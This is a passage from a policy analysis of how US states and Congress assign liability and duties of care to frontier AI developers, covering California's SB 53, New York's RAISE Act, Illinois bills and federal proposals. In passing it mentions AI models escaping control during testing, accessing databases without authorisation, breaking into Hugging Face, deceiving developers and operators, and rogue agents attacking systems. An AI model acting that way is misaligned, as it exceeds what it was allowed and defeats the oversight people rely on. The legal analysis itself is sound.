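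A company with an analysis did best in the version that explained what other analyses had achieved. This suggests that a developer should record which precautions it adopted and why, and which it rejected. Such a record would not be a reliable defence, since 76% of the mock jurors still wanted to punish the company. Jurors might be even harder on an AI developer. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that mock jurors made particularly large errors in cases with a low probability and a large loss, which frontier AI bills are meant to address.

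Viscusi's remedy is a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet stated conditions. If a company used the government's method and value of life, and a precaution failed the test, the company could show the jury its analysis but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. A company that rejected a precaution that passed would get no protection. This might work quite well for cars, where crash data give a fair idea of the probabilities. It would work less well for frontier AI, because the government could fix the value of a life but the developer would still choose P, the probability of harm, and could pick a low figure to gain protection.

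### Certifying care in advance

Under other proposals, experts would decide before anything goes wrong whether a developer is careful enough. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. A developer that met a "heightened standard of care" would get protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. It would remain liable for other harms, such as those done by a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people.

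Ball thinks courts are a poor place to develop a standard of care for AI. Very few tort cases reach trial, so there are few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar harms. Only about half of the money goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He also compares AI to electricity and telephones, noting that nobody can sue the telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. He thinks developers cannot be expected to pay for everything people do with a technology that is likely to underlie most of the economy.

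The comparison is less convincing for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because a developer, unlike a telephone company, can train its product to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. His bargain is therefore good for the public only if certification is strict. Competing certifiers would have some reason to be lenient, because developers could choose among them. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on officials noticing that a certifier has become too lenient and acting on it.

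California considered a similar idea in SB 813. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI that an approved private body had certified. The law firm Pillsbury calls this protection an affirmative defence, which a developer would have to raise and prove in court. By May, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), certification instead created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

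These differences could decide a case. Suppose a certified developer learns that users have found a way around its safeguards, does nothing for a month, and someone then uses the model to shut down a hospital. Under full immunity, the hospital could not recover anything from the developer. Under a rebuttable presumption, it could use the month of inaction to prove carelessness. A presumption might not help developers much, since plaintiffs already have to prove a defendant was careless. It would matter most when the evidence was thin, and perhaps in persuading plaintiffs to settle for less.

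Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date, but also says that plaintiffs should be able to have their cases heard in court and that courts should still be able to change the law. A rebuttable presumption fits those aims better than immunity.

Legislators later rewrote SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a bill about AI safety standards. According to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026), the governor signed a version titled "Independent verification organizations" on September 9, 2026. Even without a presumption, a developer could offer an independent verifier's approval as evidence of care, as it could offer compliance with any other standard.

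The software industry group BSA objected in August 2026 that a special California designation could diverge from international standards. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, discussing the 2025 version, warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. The second objection is more serious, because a certificate can go out of date while the developer still has its protection. The statute on ships' radios in the tug case covered transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for hearing forecasts. If Congress had presumed that any vessel complying with that statute was careful, the tugs' owner would have had a better chance of escaping liability for leaving out a cheap receiver. Certificates that lapse when a developer learns of a new danger would reduce this problem, but would give developers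 less of the certainty that makes certification attractive.

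## What did the states enact instead of a duty to limit risk?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to take reasonable care, give reasonable assurance or avoid unreasonable risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases but replaced it nine months later.

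### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of the following:

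- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers less than SB 1047's list in some ways. If human hackers follow a model's precise instructions and shut down a power grid, SB 1047 could have counted the damage, but SB 53 probably does not, because people are directing the attack. A hundred separate attacks that each do $15 million of damage could also fall outside SB 53, since no single incident reaches $1 billion. But a model that escapes its developer's control can count under SB 53 even if nothing it does afterwards would be a crime.

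The phrase "foreseeable and material" determines which risks a developer must plan for, but unlike "unreasonable", it does not limit how much risk the developer may take. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly pandemic is surely material, and a developer that has estimated it can hardly call it unforeseeable. Yet SB 53 does not require the developer to reduce that chance below any level or to compare it with the cost of a precaution.

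The law requires a developer to publish and comply with a plan, called a frontier AI framework, if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it protects the model's weights. For each topic, the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" it, so a framework might well satisfy the law even if it let the chief executive release any model whose benefits she thought outweighed its risks.

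A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

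Those penalties apply only to large developers. A company below the revenue threshold must publish a shorter report, disclose incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. This gap is significant because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells anything.

### Checking what developers report

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations or serious dangers, so their tips may be useful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a 2025 draft that would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols.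 The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and gives officials some means of checking the companies' claims. The report calls the law a first step and says California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the advice comes partly from people with a stake in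 how the law works.

The concern about incidents seems justified. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorisation. SB 53 may not require anyone to report such events. To count as a critical safety incident, an event must generally involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, unless a model has deceived its developer in a way that shows the risk has materially increased. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report its model's break-in at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little damage. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses are the best evidence available before a disaster.

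### New York's ban and its repeal

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk. Neither clause mentioned reasonable care, and nor did SB 1047's release ban. "Deploy" covered most uses of the model inside the company, but not training or evaluation.

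The attorney general could have sought an injunction and a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, or $30 million for a later one, without waiting for harm. Most fines of this kind were cut from SB 1047 in August 2024, so New York's legislature passed a stricter bill on this point than the one Newsom vetoed.

The definition of critical harm made the ban milder than it looked. It required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. If a person used the model to do the harm, the developer was responsible only if

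- its activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

These conditions brought much of negligence law back into a ban that did not mention care. They might have protected the developer with inconclusive tests, who worried mainly about an amateur making a biological weapon. Even at the pessimists' estimate of one in a thousand per year, such an attack is foreseeable but hardly probable. But a court might have read "probable" loosely, because a strict reading would have made the ban nearly useless against rare attacks.

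MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's or veto it. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of the California text but keep several of New York's provisions. As is usual for such deals in New York, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes a second one with the changes. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed the first on December 19, 2025, and the second on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

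Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That was a fair criticism of the ban, which gave no guidance on when a risk became unreasonable. Legislators could have defined the term, but they removed the ban instead.

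The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June text and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework on the same ten topics, but it must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers must file disclosure statements with it and pay its costs. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions.

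Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. This is true of the framework and reports, but the amendment deleted the two clauses that limited risk and narrowed incident reporting. The June text required a developer to report when a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The new list of incidents is the same as California's, but Morrison Foerster notes that the office can impose additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to require these reports.

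### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as the other two laws and nearly the same framework. It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its most significant difference from them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York initially passed a similar requirement, but the June 2025 text does not contain one.

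Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

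The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. If the framework allows the release of a model with a one-in-a-thousand annual risk of a mass-casualty attack, and the developer releases a model at that level of risk, the auditor should find no deviation.

The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may bring back reasonable assurance. Like a financial auditor, an auditor might have to be highly confident before reporting that a developer had complied with the act and the developer's own framework. That is much easier than being confident that a model is safe, which is closer to what SB 1047 would have required of developers before it was amended in August 2024.

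NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that the duty is impossible to meet because nobody has established standards, qualifications or methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. This objection is weaker for a compliance audit, because an auditor can check whether a developer kept a specific promise without a new science of AI safety. The auditor may still struggle with a vague promise, such as one to apply "robust" safeguards, but the developer would be responsible for the vagueness. The objection would be strong if auditors instead had to certify that models were safe.

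| Text | Limit on the risk a developer may take | Outside audit | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework sets | No | $1 million |
| New York as amended | Whatever the developer's framework sets | No | $1 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whatever the developer's framework sets | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million |

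### Illinois's proposed liability shield

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would instead have protected developers from liability for critical harms. It defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused in ways the bill listed. A developer would have qualified if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and followed the protocol before release.

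Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so the shield would have mattered most to developers that were careless without knowing it. Suppose a company tests whether its model will help people make biological weapons. It publishes its protocol, follows it and reports good results, but it tests only in English. Its rivals routinely test in other languages, which would cost the company $200,000 a year, but nobody at the company thinks of doing so. An attacker then asks in another language, gets instructions the model would have refused to give in English, and kills 120 people. At $10 million per death, the damages come to $1.2 billion.

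If the yearly chance of this attack was one in a thousand and the extra tests would have halved it, the tests would have prevented $600,000 a year in expected harm. The company was therefore negligent under the Hand formula, but not reckless. The table assumes that the families can prove the model's part in the attack and that the company can pay.

| What happened | Damages under ordinary negligence | Damages under SB 3444 |
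|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the extra tests, and 120 people died | $1.2 billion | None |
| Nobody thought of the extra tests, and 90 people died, with no other serious injuries | $900 million | $900 million |
| Executives knew the model was dangerous in other languages and released it anyway, and 120 people died | $1.2 billion, perhaps with punitive damages | The same |
| The protocol promised the extra tests, the company skipped them before release, and 120 people died | $1.2 billion | The same |

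The shield had an odd effect because it applied only to critical harms. In the first two rows, the careless company would have saved $900 million if thirty more people had died. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose, to make developers strictly liable.

The shield would also have discouraged developers from looking for problems. A company that ran extra tests, found a weakness and released the model anyway might have been reckless and lost its protection, while a company that never ran them would have been only negligent and kept it. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, and the company could choose which tests to run. The company had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so it might also have kept the shield if it stopped monitoring users a week afterwards.

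A developer that had already produced a similar protocol could also have met the publication conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill did not require the agency to find the models safe.

The bill's shield covered every critical harm, including those for which a large developer could afford to pay damages. The best argument for the shield is that the state gets useful information in exchange for giving up damages that no company could pay anyway, but this applies only to harms too large for any company to pay for.

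### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because developers would have remained liable for reckless and intentional harm and for any harm below the threshold.

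Munis also quotes two law professors who thought the bill required too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter when it does something highly dangerous. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, but it would have protected developers even from ordinary negligence claims. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

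The public seemed to agree, though the evidence is a poll by opponents of the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. If the poll asked about a complete exemption, it made the bill sound broader than it was.

In written testimony to the Illinois Senate on May 12, OpenAI withdrew its support for SB 3444 and endorsed legislation requiring outside audits. X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) says the company had never backed mandatory audits in a state bill. OpenAI probably lost little by withdrawing, because Wisor and others had already said that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill missed its committee deadline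 and went back to the Senate's assignments committee on May 22.

Both companies ended up supporting SB 315, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic said the law would set a baseline for every leading developer. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Apple, opposed it.

### Holding developers to their own thresholds

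The three state laws let each developer decide how much risk is too much, a decision that a court makes under a duty of care. Suppose one developer's framework forbids releasing a model if the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack exceeds one in a million, while a rival's sets the limit at one in a thousand. Both find that their models carry a risk of one in 10,000, and both release them. Only the first developer has broken the law, because it promised to keep the risk lower.

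The laws therefore give developers a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks creates pressure to promise more, because customers, journalists and employees can compare them and ask why one company tolerates a thousand times as much risk as another. This works only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California has to make early.

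The fines would do little to hold a developer to an expensive promise. A developer that promised monitoring that costs $20 million a year and then abandoned it would owe $3 million if California, New York and Illinois each imposed the maximum fine for a first violation. The total would be higher if officials counted each month without monitoring as a separate violation, but the laws do not specify how to count violations.

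All three laws also let a developer modify its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could presumably relax a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded it, and publish the change a few weeks afterwards. But the report it must publish with the model has to summarise its risk assessments, so readers might notice that something had changed.

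For the developer whose experts' risk estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, the decision to release depends on the framework it wrote beforehand. If the framework requires strong evidence of safety, the developer has to wait. If it allows release unless a majority of experts object, the developer may be able to go ahead, since half of them consider the risk acceptable. In either case, the developer must publish a summary of its results by the time of release, which is sooner than SB 1047 would have required, but it can redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets.

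These laws mostly turn existing practice into an obligation. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The laws require careless companies to report what careful ones already reported. Hand judged whether a whole industry's practice was good enough when he considered radios on tugs, but these laws do not require that judgment.

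### Using a framework in a lawsuit

Courts can still ask that question, because all three laws leave ordinary negligence in place. Each provides that its duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The families in the example could therefore sue the company for testing only in English, even if it had followed its framework perfectly. They could not sue for a violation of the New York or Illinois act itself, because both rule out a private right of action. In California, only the attorney general can collect the penalty.

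This does not obviously stop them from using a framework as evidence. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to suspend within a day any account that seeks help with a pathogen, but takes a month, and the user completes a weapon before then. The promise would have been evidence against the developer even before these laws. Now the delay also breaches the statute, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and that breach is further evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

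The developer would reply that the statute was meant to inform the public. SB 53's findings describe its purpose as creating more transparency, and New York's amendment copies the sentence. But the same sentence says that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care. It is also hard to see why legislators would make a developer *follow* a plan for managing catastrophic risk, rather than just publish it, unless they wanted to prevent catastrophes. The plaintiff probably has the better argument about the ignored promise, though the developer would have the better one if it had only filed a report late. In either case, the plaintiff would have to prove that the violation contributed to the injury.

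The possibility of a lawsuit makes a broken promise far more expensive than the fines do. Making the framework vaguer would not fully protect the developer, because its rivals must also publish frameworks, and a plaintiff can easily find out whether they suspend such accounts within a day. Before these laws, a plaintiff might have needed subpoenas to learn the industry's custom.

Other useful documents are harder to obtain. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a victim would probably have to get them from the developer during a lawsuit. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. That may not be long enough if a weapon takes years to build or the victims take years to trace it to a model.

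Illinois's audits could help plaintiffs most. If an auditor finds a material deviation, the audit report must explain it and include any recommendations for better compliance, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. Suppose the company in the earlier example had promised tests in several languages, and an auditor reported that the company had run them only in English. If the company ignored the finding and the attack came a year later, it could no longer say that nobody had thought of the problem, and the families might be able to prove recklessness as well as negligence.

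## What would a federal duty of care require?

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a federal bill that would have included a duty to be careful about catastrophic risk, which the state laws lack. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the top Democrat in the talks. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Reuters, September 11) that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Under the bill, the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of AI to design biological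 or nuclear weapons.

Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its models. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

The senators may not have decided what the duty would require. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that they had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. They do not appear to have published any since. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on hold. The dispute was reportedly over whether developers would only have to disclose their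 risks or the Commerce Department would also have a continuing power to seek injunctions.

### What a drafter would have to decide

Like SB 1047, the reported terms combine a duty to take reasonable steps with a test of whether the model itself is unsafe. A drafter would have to specify how the two interact and who has to prove what.

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless. The news reports don't make clear whether the secretary's power to demand "proof" of reasonable steps would change that. The power might only give the secretary the developer's test records, leaving the government to persuade a court that the developer had been careless. Or it might reverse the burden, so that a developer that failed to convince the secretary would be in breach.

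The timing of a demand for proof matters most when a developer publishes its model's weights, because a demand that arrives a week after release is too late. If the secretary had to review every model before release, the department would need enough experts to do it quickly. A developer might release a dangerous model before anyone asked for proof if the secretary could choose whether to ask.

The senators also described the harms differently. Cruz wrote about "biological or nuclear threats", and Klobuchar wrote about the greatest risks posed by AI models. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks. A bill limited to Cruz's list would not require any care to prevent a cyberattack on a power grid.

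The duty's requirements would also depend on whether the benefits of release count. In the earlier example, stopping the public from using a model to look for security flaws would prevent expected deaths valued at $65 million a year but cost honest users $200 million. A secretary who considered only safety would require the restriction, but one who applied the Hand formula would not. If the bill did not mention benefits, developers could cite the mower and bicycle cases, in which judges balanced costs and benefits. Those cases would carry more weight under a federal law than under a California one, because federal courts would be interpreting a federal statute. The government could still cite the nuclear case, which is also federal.

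Court review protects a developer more if the department has to sue than if the developer does. If the department could block a model on its own authority, the model would normally stay off the market while the developer sued, and the judge might ask only whether the department had enough evidence for its decision. If the department had to ask a judge for an order, it would have to prove its case first, and it would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

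### Is this reasonable assurance under another name?

Under SB 1047, the difference between reasonable care and reasonable assurance mattered most for the careful developer with inconclusive tests. Half of that developer's experts put the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack at one in a million, and the other half put it at one in a thousand. The table compares this developer with one that skipped its tests, assuming that the government checks before release and that releasing a model on inconclusive evidence is not careless in itself.

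| What someone must prove | Developer with inconclusive tests | Developer that skipped the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The government must prove the developer was careless | Can release | Cannot release |
| The developer must prove it was careful | Can release | Cannot release |
| The government must prove the model is too dangerous | Can probably release | Can release, unless the government's own tests find the danger |
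| The developer must prove the model is safe enough | Cannot release | Cannot release |

Only the last row amounts to reasonable assurance. Requiring a developer to prove its care to an official does not turn care into assurance. This developer can meet that requirement by producing its test records and showing that no rival did better, even though it cannot prove that the model is safe.

In practice, an official might not keep reasonable care separate from reasonable assurance. Before release there is no accident to investigate, so the test results are the most informative evidence. A secretary who reads that half the experts put the chance of mass casualties at one in a thousand will probably want more than proof that the tests were well run. She would also be blamed more for approving a disaster than for delaying a product. Reasonable care includes responding sensibly to a doubtful result,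 so she could refuse the release without changing the legal standard. A secretary mainly worried about losing a technological race with China might instead accept weak evidence. The official's attitude could therefore matter more than whether the law requires "care" or "assurance".

A duty of care that includes approval before release could be stricter than even the version of SB 1047 that required reasonable assurance. Under that version, the developer decided for itself whether its evidence was good enough, and the state had to sue if it disagreed.

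The Senate proposal seems to have been milder than that. As reported, the secretary could ask for proof of care, but the government would have to decide that a model was unsafe before blocking it. This combines the second and third rows. The need to make that decision also explains why the senators wanted government auditors. Without its own tests, the government would have little evidence against a developer that had avoided collecting any.

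### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Tech Times UK's summary of the report, *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found a qualifying risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. At the department's request, a federal judge could then order the developer to stop releasing or using the model. The model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

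The numbers match those in SB 53, but SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk rather than an imminent one. It is reasonable to set a higher bar for stopping a release than for requiring a company to write a plan, but "imminent" is a much higher bar. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year. At $13 million per death, the Hand formula would justify spending up to $13 billion a year to remove that risk, yet few people would call the attack imminent. A cyberattack that is certain to kill 40 people next week is imminent, but it would not count unless it also did more than $1 billion of damage.

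The word "imminent" fits biological weapons especially poorly, because someone who gets a model's help today might need two years to produce one. The department could argue that the danger becomes imminent at release if nobody can recall the model afterwards. A judge might accept that argument, but the drafters could easily have written it into the bill if they meant it.

The reporting deadline also leaves a gap, because an evaluator that noticed a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment would not have to report it until the assessment ended. Developers could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Tech Times UK mentions the possible conflict of interest, which also exists in financial auditing. Even if its fee is fixed, an evaluator that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

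Anthropic has been fairly consistent about this. In 2024 it told California legislators that an imminent risk of catastrophe was one of the few things that should allow the state to act before harm occurs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, a spokesperson said the new draft represents proposals the company has advocated since June. The draft would prevent other federal departments from suspending a model under the framework, and would override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations.

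### Standards set in advance

Cantwell was not part of the Thune negotiations, although she had commented on them. On October 7 she published her own framework, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). NIST would write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Government and outside experts would test models continuously.

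This puts the burden on the developer, as in the last row of the table, but the developer would have to meet whatever standard NIST writes rather than show that the model is "safe enough". Suppose NIST required outside biologists to spend 500 hours trying to get dangerous help from a model. The developer with inconclusive tests could pay for the 500 hours and pass. If NIST instead required evidence that the yearly chance of an attack was below one in a million, the same developer would fail. The first standard is a detailed rule about conduct, and the second demands more than SB 1047's reasonable assurance because it specifies the acceptable risk. Cantwell's word "measurable" suggests a numerical standard, but NIST had acknowledged in its earlier AI guidance that experts did not agree on how to measure such risks reliably.

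The framework is not a bill, and it leaves the penalties open. A committee aide told Roll Call that they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide also suggested dividing the tests, so that government national security experts might check whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, while outside firms might check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

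The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, stays closer to the state laws. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties and injunctions for noncompliance, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The audits would cover more than those in Illinois. Under the text in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a licensed private body would assess whether the developer's framework is adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An auditor could therefore object to a framework that allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass casualties. But "acceptable" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable", and auditors would lack the century of court decisions that helps interpret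 "reasonable".

An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made deployment conditional on compliance with federal requirements and imposed steep daily fines on violators, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. Daily fines grow until the violation ends, so they avoid one weakness of the state laws, whose $1 million maximum fine may be less than the cost of the precaution.

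### Making it easier to sue

Other members of Congress want to strengthen liability after harm has occurred. On September 29, 2025, the day SB 53 became law, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Under the text on congress.wiki, a developer would be liable if the claimant proves by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the developer failed to use reasonable care in designing the product. The official text from the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee defines a covered product as an artificial intelligence system, so the act would apply to a small company's homework helper as well as a frontier model.

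For a design claim, the claimant would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The families of the 120 people killed after a company tested its model only in English could probably show this, because rivals had models that refused in other languages too. But if nobody in the industry knew how to make a safer model, the families would have to rely on an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". This exception matters for frontier AI because it would let a court find that a developer should not have released a model at all. The word "manifestly" suggests that the exception would not apply to a developer whose experts were evenly split.

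The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary lists other grounds for liability, including failure to warn, and says the act would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. This would help address Andreessen Horowitz's point that contracts often rule out negligence claims by a developer's own customers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could all sue within four years. The law firm also questions the fairness of applying the act to harm that occurred before it passed. Doing so may compensate victims, but it can't affect how much care anyone took before the harm occurred.

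Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed another liability law on the day Cantwell published her framework. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would be useful after a catastrophe, because most of the victims would have no prior relationship with the developer.

A week earlier, on September 30, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. One advantage of criminal liability over damages is that an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. But serious crimes usually require intent, knowledge or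 at least recklessness, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a company that never noticed its agent was dangerous.

| Proposal | Standard | Threshold | Enforcer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Reasonable steps, undefined | "Catastrophic risks" from the most advanced models | Commerce secretary, with government auditors | Blocked release, which the developer can challenge in court |
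| Anthropic's draft | No "foreseeable, imminent risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in three scenarios | Commerce Department, after an evaluator's report | Court order suspending release or use |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST standards | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Government and independent testers | No release without an audit; penalties undecided |
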